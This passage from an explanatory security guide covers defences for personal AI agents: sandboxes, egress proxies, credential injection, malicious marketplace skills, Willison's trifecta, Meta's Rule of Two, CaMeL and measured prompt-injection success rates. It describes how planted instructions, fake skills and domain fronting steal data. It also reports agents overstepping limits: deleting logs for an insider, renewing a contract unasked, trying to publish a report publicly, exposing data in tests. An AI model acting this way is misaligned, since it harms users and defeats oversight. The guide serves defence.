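The technology explains part of this. Bubblewrap and Docker fix what a program can see when it starts, and Landlock's restrictions cannot be loosened once they are applied. Zhong and colleagues point out that none of these tools can pause a command to ask the user about an unexpected file. Their file system, YoloFS, can do this, and it holds changes back for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, with fewer interruptions. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes.

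Even with existing tools, a harness could restart a blocked command in a slightly more permissive sandbox instead of running it with no sandbox. Zed comes closer to this by having its agent request a specific extra privilege and give a reason, so the user has some chance of making a good decision.

When the only way around a restriction is to run a command entirely outside the sandbox, repeated prompts to do so teach users to see the sandbox as an obstacle. Zhong and colleagues conclude from their reports that these prompts push people to disable it entirely. A thread on Cursor's forum, *New (?) agent sandbox thing seems pointless*, shows how this happens. The first user sees no point in a sandbox that a command can leave as soon as it runs into a problem. Another likes the idea, but finds that connections to two databases fail every time. A reply explains where to turn the sandbox off. These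 are only a few posts, but the complaints are reasonable. Betts and colleagues report that only a third of requests on supported platforms run in the sandbox.

A more lasting remedy is to fit the sandbox to the work beforehand. In its managed settings, OpenAI adds the usual development folder to the places where Codex may write, and permits only the sandboxed modes. Claude Code has a strict mode that ignores requests to rerun a command outside the sandbox. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. Whoever configures it must also be able to tell a command that needs access to one more folder from one that should not run at all.

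The translator probably can't do that, and Anthropic designed Claude Cowork on the assumption that its users can't. In the first version, no program outside the virtual machine could grant an exception, so a prompt could not lead the user to approve one. Some tasks fail under this design, and the user has to do them another way or go without. For someone who cannot judge a shell command, this is still better than a sandbox that allows exceptions she is bound to approve.

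## Control of network traffic, credentials and add-ons

A file sandbox limits what an agent can read, but the agent can still send what it reads to any computer it can reach. The translator's coding agent can open everything in the website's folder, which might now include a customer list she copied in for testing. The agent could upload the list, or put the names into a web address and request that page, which looks like ordinary browsing. File rules wouldn't prevent either, because she wants the agent to read the folder.

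Koi Security (2026) found an add-on for OpenClaw that posed as a weather tool, read a file in which OpenClaw kept secrets, and sent the contents to a public web address. A rule blocking access to the file or a rule blocking traffic to that address could have stopped it, but only the network rule is an option when the agent needs the file for its work.

### One request through a proxy

A proxy is a program that makes network requests on behalf of other programs. IMDA recommends routing all of an agent's outbound traffic through a proxy that enforces a policy. A simple firewall list only permits or blocks destinations, while a proxy can also inspect requests, change them and limit how many the agent makes.

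Suppose the translator's agent needs a package that creates PDF invoices. It runs the install command inside the sandbox, and the command tries to contact the package registry, a public site that distributes code. The sandbox can reach the internet only through the proxy, which runs on the laptop but outside the sandbox. The proxy finds the registry in its allow list, the list of sites that the translator has approved, and then inspects the request. A strict proxy checks what the request would do as well as where it is going. Isorun's *Credential Injection*, for example, describes rules that let an agent send prompts to a model but not delete anything through the same site's administration functions. The proxy logs the request, forwards it and passes the reply back to the agent.

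Suppose a comment hidden in the package contains an instruction for the agent to upload the customer list to a site the translator has never approved. The site isn't on the proxy's list of approved sites, so the proxy blocks the request, logs the attempt and returns an error to the agent. The customer list stays on the laptop even if the model was fooled.

This works only if all outgoing traffic has to pass through the proxy. Operators often use a setting to direct programs to the proxy, but Anthropic notes that some programs ignore it, including those that use the built-in web-request function of Node.js, a common platform for web software. These programs connect directly unless something blocks them. In Anthropic's stricter designs, the container or virtual machine has no network connection of its own, only a private channel to the proxy.

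Most programs encrypt their web traffic, so an ordinary proxy sees the name of the site but not the contents of the request. Anthropic's sandbox works this way by default and relies on the site name that the program supplies. Malicious code can exploit this by naming an approved site but reaching a different one on the same hosting service, a technique called domain fronting. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can catch this. Setting one up takes some experience, because the operator has to install a certificate that makes programs in the sandbox accept the proxy in place of the real site.

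An allow list helps least when an approved site accepts uploads. An agent may need GitHub to download code, but an attacker can open a GitHub account too. The attacker could then plant text containing a key to that account and instructions to upload the customer list there. The proxy would forward the request because GitHub is on the allow list. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a group of OpenClaw add-ons that sent stolen cryptocurrency keys out through Telegram, a service some operators use to chat with their agents. Permitting only downloads from a site helps, although even a download request can carry some data in its address. A short allow list protects better. An agent that researches the open web can't have a short list, so it should not also hold private data.

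### Keeping keys away from the agent

Agents need to log in to services, and an agent that holds a key can leak it. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, points out that an agent needs only the effect of a credential, not possession of it. Credential injection separates the two by having the proxy add the key to each request. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how this works in its sandboxes:

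1. The operator stores the real key in the computer's keychain, outside the sandbox.
2. Inside the sandbox, the agent finds only a placeholder, such as the text `proxy-managed`.
3. The agent sends a request to, say, GitHub, with the placeholder where the key should be.
4. The proxy checks whether the key belongs to the site that the request is going to.
5. If it does, the proxy overwrites the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

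If planted text leads the agent to reveal its keys, the attacker gets a placeholder that is useless outside the sandbox. Overwriting the keys also makes the GitHub upload harder, since the proxy would normally replace the attacker's key with the operator's. NVIDIA has built a similar router for model calls, which removes any credentials the sandbox supplies before adding the real ones.

SSH keys, which are files used to log in to another machine, need a different method. Docker lets programs in the sandbox request signatures made with a key without reading or copying it. If the translator's web host uses an SSH key, her agent could publish the website this way.

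Injection protects the key, but it doesn't stop the agent from misusing the account. If the agent asks to delete a database and the key permits it, the proxy will attach the key and forward the request. IMDA therefore wants the intermediary to fetch the credential from a secure vault for each request, and each credential to be narrow, short-lived and revoked after use. Docker's proxy doesn't ensure this by itself, because it injects whatever the operator has stored, even a broad key that never expires. A real token can also end up inside the sandbox, for instance when someone logs in there to an agent whose logins Docker doesn't manage.

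Even so, injection would have helped at PocketOS, because the agent could not have found a token that the company kept outside its environment.

### What a thief gains

| Stolen credential | What the thief can do | When the access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Personal password | Almost anything the owner can, often including resetting passwords for other services, unless a second login step stops the thief | When the owner notices, changes the password and ends open sessions |
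| Long-lived key | Whatever the key permits, from any computer and usually with no second login step | When someone revokes the key, which may take years |
| Token that expires in an hour | Whatever the token permits | Within the hour, unless the thief can also renew the token |

Expiry helps most when nobody notices that a credential has been stolen. A thief who copies a long-lived key in March can still use it in October, but a one-hour token stops working within the hour. Expiry does much less against a fast attack, since an hour is enough time to copy a mailbox, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Only a credential with narrow permissions limits the damage from a fast attack. Expiry also doesn't help while the attacker still controls the agent, because the agent will keep receiving new tokens.

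The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. If a service offers only long-lived keys, operators can replace them regularly. IMDA adds that operators should replace them immediately if the agent behaves oddly or an add-on turns out to be malicious.

### Accounts of its own

IMDA advises operators to create accounts and tokens solely for the agent instead of lending it their own. The translator could open a second mailbox, forward only invoices to it, and give the agent the login. An attacker who took over the agent would find a few months of invoices but no password-reset emails for her bank. If something went wrong, she could close that mailbox without losing access to her own. The service's records would also show which actions were the agent's, whereas with a shared login she may be unable to tell whether she or the agent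 deleted a message.

The six agencies go further and want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, with keys it shares with no other agent. This is realistic for a company with an IT department. Such a company also has to decide whose access rights an agent uses when it serves several people. The translator can get most of the benefit from a second mailbox and a shared folder.

Separate accounts make an agent less convenient to use. An agent with its own mailbox can't answer a client from the operator's address, and the operator has to share each new thing the agent needs. This removes part of the appeal of a personal assistant like the one in Rudolph's example, which writes to relatives in the operator's name, but makes almost no difference for an agent that files invoices.

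### Controls outside the agent's reach

If the agent can edit the proxy's allow list, an attacker can plant text telling it to add the attacker's site. The agent might also edit the list on its own because the list blocks its task. IMDA therefore says that the outbound policy, the logs and the stop switch must run in a separate layer that the agent cannot reach or modify.

The six agencies give the example of an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the evidence of what the insider did. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, that a person review any request to delete them, and that agents be unable to change their own privileges. Logs can also be lost without an attack. By default, OpenClaw writes its logs to a temporary folder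 that the computer clears at every restart, so IMDA tells operators to move them to a permanent one. That folder, or a copy of it, should be somewhere the agent cannot write.

A proxy outside the agent's environment can also serve as a stop switch, because the operator can set it to refuse every request. Unlike Summer Yue's messages, this switch does not depend on the model. If the model runs on a company's servers, refusing every request also cuts the harness off from the model, so the agent cannot choose another action. A command already running on the computer will continue until someone ends it. A job the agent has started on a remote service will also continue, and to stop it the operator has to cancel it there or revoke the agent's credentials.

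OpenClaw's default set-up cannot meet IMDA's requirement, because without a sandbox the agent can change nearly any setting or log that the operator can. The operator should therefore either keep the proxy and logs on another machine or run the agent in a sandbox.

### Add-ons as software from strangers

Sandboxes and proxies are designed for threats that come from what the agent reads during its work, but operators also install threats themselves, as add-ons. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, describes an OpenClaw skill as a small package built around an instruction file called SKILL.md, sometimes with scripts and other files. Plugins and tool servers extend an agent in similar ways. All three may use the agent's access, and the operator rarely knows who wrote them.

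Unlike an ordinary program, a skill from a stranger can do harm through its written instructions as well as its code, because the agent loads those instructions and follows them. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) explain in *ClawHub Security Signals* that tool servers carry the same risk, since each server supplies descriptions of its tools and an agent may treat a description as an instruction.

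ClawHub is OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills. Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills there and reported on 1 February 2026 that 341 were malicious. By 16 February it had found 824 malicious skills, in a marketplace of more than 10,700. The malicious share fell from about 12% to 8% because the marketplace grew faster than the number of malicious skills found.

Of the first 341 malicious skills, 335 belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. These skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube summarisers, Gmail connectors and ClawHub's own software with the name slightly misspelt. Each had a professional-looking page with a "Prerequisites" section that listed a helper program to install first. On a Mac, this meant pasting a command that installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent by the month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys, documents and cryptocurrency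 wallets. On Windows, the helper came in a password-protected archive, which virus scanners cannot open. A user who followed these steps ran the malware in an ordinary terminal, outside any sandbox or proxy around the agent.

Two other skills worked as described but contained a hidden line of code that gave the attacker remote control of the computer whenever the user ran a search.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that a publisher in the campaign needed only a text file and an account more than a week old, and that a second security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February. That total is higher than Koi's, and the teams may have counted differently. *MalSkillBench* (2026) also attributes most of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills it collected to a few large campaigns. The totals therefore measure how much a few attackers uploaded and are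 weak evidence of how many people those attackers harmed.

### What ClawHub has done since

In February, OpenClaw began sending every new skill to VirusTotal. ClawHub blocks skills rated malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones and rescans everything daily. OpenClaw cautioned that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe.

Later studies supported this. *MalSkills* (2026) reports a scan of 150,108 skills on seven marketplaces. Human reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious, 230 of them on ClawHub, and about 90% of the 400 stole data. Three of the marketplaces already had security checks but still held 262 malicious skills that nobody had reported. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five more that ClawHub had not blocked. One hid its command in a file with 22 MB of filler, more than many scanners will read. Another gave financial advice with referral links that earned its publisher money,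 and the publisher could change the recommended products at any time. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

Since June, ClawHub has checked each skill with three scanners before publication, and an AI model gives a verdict based on their findings. OpenClaw also attaches a Skill Card to every skill, listing its publisher, capabilities and scan results. Koc and colleagues analysed the verdicts on 67,453 skills and found 206 malicious and 25,504 suspicious. 82% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner, mostly because the three look for different things, so relying on any one of them would miss a great deal. But the "suspicious" label covers 38% of the marketplace, including many skills that are merely powerful, so users will probably learn to ignore it.

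Digital signatures for skills were only a proposal when Koc and colleagues wrote. A signature can show who published a skill and whether anyone has changed it, but criminals can also sign skills.

A scan is also out of date as soon as the skill's behaviour changes. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how a security firm published a harmless-looking skill in June that told the agent to fetch further instructions from a link. After the skill passed every check, the firm changed what the link returned. Scanning the package again would not have helped, because only the linked content had changed. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that real attackers cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials, and that one family of such skills reached 1.7 million downloads.

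The problem extends beyond ClawHub and was still occurring in late November. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes fake versions of popular coding-agent skills that install a password stealer. Researchers counted 487 public code repositories containing the stealer. One of the fake skills was still on the skills.sh marketplace and had passed three security audits.

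### Checks before installing an add-on

- **Find out who published it.** Underhill (2026), in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, warns of publishers with official-looking names, so it is safer to follow a link from the real company's own site. Download counts and ratings are poor evidence, because the ClawHavoc attackers inflated theirs.
- **Read the instructions in full.** Reject a skill that asks for a pasted command, a password-protected archive or a helper program from an unfamiliar site. Reject one that fetches further instructions from a link.
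- **Compare its access with its purpose.** A weather tool has no business reading a secrets file. IMDA suggests looking at any code that touches files, the shell, the network or credentials.
- **Read the scan result.** A "malicious" verdict should settle the matter, and a "suspicious" one is a reason to read the details. A clean result is weak evidence of safety.
- **Fix the version.** The six agencies recommend an allow list of approved tools and versions. Automatic updates let a publisher replace the code that the operator checked.
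- **Try it without real data.** Run the add-on in a sandbox with dummy credentials, then compare the sites in the proxy's log with those in the documentation. Unit 42 treats any mismatch as a warning sign.

These checks are also worthwhile for add-ons from honest publishers. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites an audit of 31,132 skills in which 26% had at least one vulnerability, and skills with scripts were about twice as likely to have one.

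The translator can't audit code, but she often won't have to. About 80% of the skills that Koc and colleagues collected had no files besides the instructions, which she can read like any other document. She can also write her own skill for filing invoices, which is only a page of plain text. For a skill that contains code, she needs a publisher she has good reason to trust or someone who can read the code for her.

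Deleting a malicious add-on may not be enough to undo the harm. *MalSkillBench* describes a skill that, after a single use, made every later session of the agent download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never opened the skill again. The user would have to replace every credential the agent could reach and set up its environment from scratch.

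## When to keep an agent away from sensitive data

Anyone who knows the translator's email address can send malicious text to the agent that reads her inbox, whereas a malicious add-on can do nothing until an operator installs it. Sandboxes, proxies and separate accounts limit the damage this text can do, but she still has to decide which data the agent should be able to read.

### Three capabilities that together allow a leak

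Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a simple test. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can easily make an agent leak data if it combines three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to send data out.

An attacker could email an assistant claiming that its user wants her password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. The theft works only if the attacker's text reaches the model and the agent can both open the reset emails and send them somewhere. If the operator removes any one of these three capabilities, the theft fails, even if the attack fools the model completely.

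It can be hard to notice when an agent has all three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An email tool gives an agent both private data and untrusted content. Almost any tool that uses the network can send data out. An agent can leak data by loading an image or by showing the user a link that the user then clicks. In 2025, researchers found all three capabilities in one tool server for GitHub. It could read public issues (which anyone can file), read private code, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that exposed what it had read.

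Willison lists more than a dozen products with this kind of flaw, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft's Copilot. Their makers fixed most of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But no maker can do this when users combine separate tools themselves, as OpenClaw's users do.

The test covers only theft. An email that persuades an agent to empty a mailbox does its damage without sending anything out.

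### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea to this kind of damage. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file, booking a flight or paying a bill. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants a person to approve the agent's actions or some other reliable method to check them.

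The rule applies to each session because a new session starts without the text an attacker may have planted in the old one, unless the agent keeps that text in memory between sessions.

Meta also allows an agent to switch properties within a session, but only in one direction. For example, the agent could research a question on the open web with no private data, then lose its ability to communicate before opening internal files. The opposite order would be unsafe, because the private data would already be in the model's input when the agent went online.

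The rule is easy to apply but crude. It treats saving an invoice to a folder and paying ten thousand euros to a stranger alike, because both change state. An agent with all three properties needs another safeguard, but one with only two can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads web pages and posts messages could spread spam without any private data. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that approval fails if the user confirms without checking.

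### Four set-ups

An email assistant typically has all three properties as soon as the operator connects it. Meta describes three ways to remove one of them. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, but this would exclude invoices from new suppliers, and an attacker might take over a trusted sender's account. It could work without sensitive data, which the translator can come close to by giving it a second mailbox that receives only invoices. The third way is to let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

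Filing invoices doesn't require sending mail, so she can remove the agent's ability to do so. Saving attachments still changes state, so a strict reading of Meta's rule would require her to approve each save. That seems excessive if the agent can only add files to one folder. Her chat app should not automatically load images from the agent's reports, because the image requests could carry data out.

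**A web researcher** must read pages by strangers and send requests to many sites, so the operator should remove its access to private data. Meta suggests running the browser in a sandbox with no saved logins and telling users how the agent might share what they type. The user's request can itself be sensitive. If the translator wants help with the terminology of a confidential contract, she should ask about individual terms rather than paste in the contract.

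A coding agent working on private code has access to sensitive data and can usually run commands and upload changes. It also takes in untrusted input, because strangers write the packages it installs and the public issues it reads. Meta's example for this case filters the agent's input by author, which requires the company to track who wrote each piece of code.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) assumes that the agent will read untrusted text and describes how to limit the effects of that text. In its example, a developer asks the agent to fix a bug, and text in the private repository tells the agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. Repository rules block both changes, limits on outbound traffic help contain any leak, and the agent can propose a fix but not merge it. The agent might still waste time or propose something harmful, but a person sees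 the proposal before it takes effect. This approach is more realistic for most developers, provided the code contains no passwords.

A bookkeeping agent shows why Meta widened the third property. Suppose the agent can read bank statements and supplier invoices and make payments, but has no other connection to the outside. It would be hard to make it leak the accounts, but a forged invoice could trick it into paying a criminal. It could also overspend with no attacker involved. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract. The agent should therefore prepare payments and leave a person to make them, ideally by logging in to the bank separately.

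### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Some tasks really do need all three capabilities. Developers can make these safer by dividing the work between two models, so that the one reading untrusted text has no tools and the one planning the actions never sees that text. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is a strict version of this idea. Suppose the translator asks such an agent to add up this morning's invoices and email the total to her accountant:

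1. A planning model, which sees her request but not her mail, writes a short program. The program fetches the messages, extracts an amount from each invoice, adds them up, looks up the accountant's address and sends the total.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When a step requires understanding an email, the interpreter gives the text to a second model, which has no tools and returns only the amount.
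4. The interpreter records where each value came from and doesn't show it to the planning model.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. The policy might allow the program to send mail only to addresses from the translator's request or her address book.

If an invoice contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the second model may be misled by it, but it cannot forward anything and can only return a wrong amount. The planning model never receives the instruction, so the instruction cannot add a step to the program.

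CaMeL seems to make agents only modestly less useful on average. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, the researchers' agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. But it is least suited to the open-ended requests that make a personal agent attractive. If the translator says "do whatever my accountant asks in her last email", the planning model cannot write the program without reading the email. Someone also has to write the policies, and strict policies lead to more approval prompts.

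Separation also doesn't ensure that the data is accurate. A forged invoice can still supply a false amount, and a policy that lets the agent pay any bank account named in an invoice would let it pay the forger.

Willison points out that such designs are for developers and don't help users who combine tools themselves. The translator could do something similar by having an agent without tools copy dates and amounts into a spreadsheet, which she checks before another agent uses it. Dates and amounts are safer than free text, because a column that accepts only numbers can't contain an instruction.

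### How often attacks succeed

Operators could be less strict about combining the three capabilities if models hardly ever followed planted instructions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some evidence that this is becoming true. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test coding agents in July 2026. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, 10 times each. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as stolen data or financial fraud.

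None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 when an automated reviewer checked the models' actions. Without the reviewer, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with OpenAI's reviewer and 19.03% without it.

The sponsor's products did best, so the test's design deserves scrutiny. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then used them on the others. The test therefore measures how well those models resist attacks that worked on Opus 4.7, not how well they resist an attacker who adapts to them. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which lacked protections that Anthropic and OpenAI build into theirs. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

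Seeing no successes in 720 tries also doesn't rule out risk. If the tries were independent and the true success rate were 0.4%, all 720 would still fail about one time in twenty.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from September, have since reported results for two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Some of the tests come from Gray Swan, a security company that built its benchmark with model developers and government institutes in the UK and US.

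| Test | Design | Newer model | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark, reported by Anthropic and OpenAI | About 1,800 attacks from public competitions; chance of at least one success in 15 tries | Fable 5.1: 1.0%; GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% | Fable 5: 6.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% |
| Gray Swan's trained attacker on coding tasks, reported by Anthropic | 40 scenarios with 200 tries each; filters for planted text switched on | Fable 5.1: 2.05% of tries, with a success in 18 scenarios | Fable 5: 2.42% of tries, with a success in 20 scenarios |
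| A stronger version of that attacker, reported by Anthropic | Same 40 scenarios and filters; longer training on more varied attacks | Fable 5.1: 12.80% of tries, with a success in 36 scenarios | Fable 5: 34.09% of tries, with a success in 39 scenarios |
| Anthropic's own browser test | 110 scenarios with 10 tries each; automated reviewer switched on | Fable 5.1: no successes | Fable 5: one success |
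| OpenAI's own automated attacks | Planted instructions in outside content | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% of tries | Previous result: 3.77% of tries |

The newer models resist known attacks much better than their predecessors, but do far worse when the attacker can practise on the test scenarios. Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, because real attackers don't know the set-up they are attacking and risk detection with each attempt. That argument is fair for a company's private system but weaker for a popular open-source agent with default settings, because an attacker can install a copy, connect it to the same model and practise in private.

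In the coding tests, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered in place of Fable 5.1 whenever one of Anthropic's safety filters suspected that a request involved hacking. Opus 4.8 handled most of the requests, and all of the stronger attacker's successes were against it. Fable 5.1 itself may therefore be much more robust than the table suggests. But operators get the same substitution, so the combined rate is the one that matters to them.

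These figures no longer describe the newest model, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor in November.

### How small rates add up

An attacker can try more than once. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each try has a 5.83% chance of success, an attacker has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. If each try has a 0.09% chance, the attacker's overall chance is about 2% in 20 tries but 59% in 1,000. Only attacks that reach the agent count as tries. The translator may receive a thousand emails in a month, but probably very few of them contain an attack written for an AI agent.

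The formula also assumes that the tries are independent, and the Gray Swan results show that they aren't. At 2.05% per try, 200 independent tries would produce at least one success in about 98% of scenarios, or 39 out of 40. The attacker succeeded in only 18, so the successes must have been concentrated in scenarios that were much more vulnerable than the rest. The formula therefore overstates the risk for a typical set-up and understates it for a vulnerable one, and an operator can't easily tell which she has.

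Attacks on different people are not independent either. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and many of the agents reading it will run the same model in the same harness. An email that works on one of these agents may well work on most of them, so an occasional attack can hit many people at once even if the average success rate is low.

### Whether near-zero rates are good enough

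In 2025, Willison dismissed products that promise to stop 95% of attacks, writing that in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". If 5% of attacks get through, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 independent tries. Attackers will also favour the kinds of attack that the filter misses. Developers have fixes for many older attacks on websites that work whatever the attacker types, but nobody has such a fix for prompt injection.

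The best reply is that recent rates are far below 5%, which changes the trade-off. Suppose 20 attacks a year reach the translator's agent. At a success rate of 5.83% per attack, she would probably suffer a leak within the year, while at 0.09% she could expect about one every 55 years. She already accepts similar risks from human helpers, such as a bookkeeper who might fall for a forged email. If the agent saves her several hours a week and the data is a folder of invoices, the lower rate may well be acceptable.

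Some evidence from outside the laboratories supports this. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which people emailed an OpenClaw test agent to try to make it reveal a secret. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had succeeded. The agent used Opus 4.6 and had written rules against acting on instructions in email. Willison thinks this suggests that the companies' training is making prompt injection much harder. But few of the volunteers' attempts may have come from skilled attackers.

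After the Trajectory Labs results, Willison wanted more independent confirmation and still preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that got past Claude Code's automated reviewer in about 80% of trials. The agent never followed an instruction from the attacker, so this was not a classic prompt injection. Still, it shows that a success rate of zero in a test applies only to the kinds of attack tested. Rehberger and Willison both concluded that unattended agents should run in a sandbox, with restricted network access and no access to the user's credentials.

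Willison's grading standard now seems too strict for data whose loss would be a nuisance, but it is still right when the loss would be a disaster. An attack's success rate doesn't measure how much harm the attack does when it works. A 2% annual risk to last month's invoices is tolerable, but the same risk is too high for a client's unpublished merger documents, because leaking them could end the translator's career. Better models are a good reason to give agents more ordinary data, but not the most sensitive data.

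### Leaks without an attacker

Removing untrusted content stops an attacker from planting instructions, but even when the agent works as intended, a provider that hosts the model receives much of what the agent reads. If the translator asks her agent to find one clause in a client's contract, the whole contract may go to the provider.

Whether sending a file to the model's provider matters depends on the user's obligations and the provider's terms, such as how long it keeps data and whether it trains on that data. A confidentiality agreement may forbid the user to share a document with any third party, however careful that party is. The user could remove names and figures before the agent reads the file, or use a model that runs on their own computer. A local model avoids the transfer, but it may be less capable and easier to fool.

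Requiring approval before an agent sends anything comes too late to keep sensitive data from the agent. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. A person can stop a draft from going out, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive records.

Agents can also send data to the wrong place by themselves. Anthropic describes a case of its own in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated reviewer blocked the attempt.

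OpenAI tested its models for such errors in simulated email, messaging and sales programs, using ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. Every task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly exposed data in 14.1% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 4.3%. When OpenAI added instructions about when to ask the user first, the rate fell to 8.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol but stayed about the same for Astra, at 4.5%. OpenAI designed the tasks to be hard, so leaks should be much rarer in ordinary work. Still, the results suggest that the translator should not rely on instructions to protect a confidential file, even when no attacker is involved.

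### What governments advise

Official advice is stricter than either Willison's test or Meta's rule. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

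After the gym story in August, ASD similarly advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and avoid giving them broad access or decision-making authority. It also said a person should review, approve and monitor what the agent does, particularly when it deals with outside services or affects other people.

Singapore's IMDA advises against giving OpenClaw financial information, passwords, or any data that would cause harm or embarrassment if it became public. It also advises individuals against using OpenClaw for financial transactions.

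These rules classify the data itself, whereas Willison and Meta look at what the agent could do with it. Withholding the data protects against more kinds of failure, because an agent that never receives a medical letter can't leak it to an attacker, send it to a provider or attach it to the wrong email. Resistance to injection has improved since May, but that doesn't remove the risk of sending the letter to a provider or attaching it to the wrong email.

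The official rules are also hard to comply with. Almost any inbox contains something embarrassing, so a literal reading would rule out email assistants altogether, and even the translator's invoices count as financial information. Many operators will ignore such a broad ban and may then give their agents access to everything. A better approach is to follow the ban strictly where a leak would do lasting harm, and to let an agent that lacks at least one of the three capabilities use limited copies of less sensitive data.

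The table applies this approach. It is more permissive about invoices and bank statements than IMDA's list, and it is meant for operators who accept the provider's terms for any data the agent reads.

| Data | Access is defensible if | Access is not defensible if |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages and documents | The agent has no private files or logins | The agent can also post or buy things without approval |
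| Invoices and receipts | They are in a separate mailbox or folder, and the agent cannot send data out or make payments | The agent reaches them through a login to the operator's main mailbox |
| A whole personal mailbox | It receives no password resets or confidential documents, and the agent can only read messages and prepare drafts | The agent can send mail, delete messages or browse the web without approval |
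| Private source code | The code contains no keys, the agent can reach only a few approved sites, and a person merges its changes | The agent reads public issues or unknown packages and can upload files anywhere |
| Bank statements and accounts | The agent works on exported copies, cannot send data out, and leaves payments to a person | The agent has the bank login |
| Clients' confidential documents | The client has agreed, and the agent has no untrusted input or no way to send data out | A confidentiality agreement forbids sharing them, or the agent browses the web in the same session |
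| Health records and identity documents | An organisation with a legal basis for using them has approved both the system and the provider | An individual gives them to a general-purpose personal agent |
| Passwords, keys and recovery codes | A proxy adds a narrow, short-lived credential outside the agent's environment | The agent can read them |

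## Who approves an agent's actions

Many safeguards for sensitive data depend on a person approving an action before it runs. The person can answer a prompt for each action, or set standing rules that allow, forbid or require a prompt for a whole class of actions. An automated reviewer, which is a separate model, can also allow or block each action in the person's place. Most products now combine these methods, so an operator has to choose which method handles which decisions.

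### A person answers each prompt

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a rate of 97.1% for Amazon's coding agent. The usual explanation is approval fatigue, in which people who answer many similar prompts stop reading them.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that human reviewers are fatigued, because most prompts concern safe commands. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of requests. Testing whether people read the prompts requires planting a command they should refuse.

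In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people would approve a clearly dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the purpose, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the study software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did nothing if approved.

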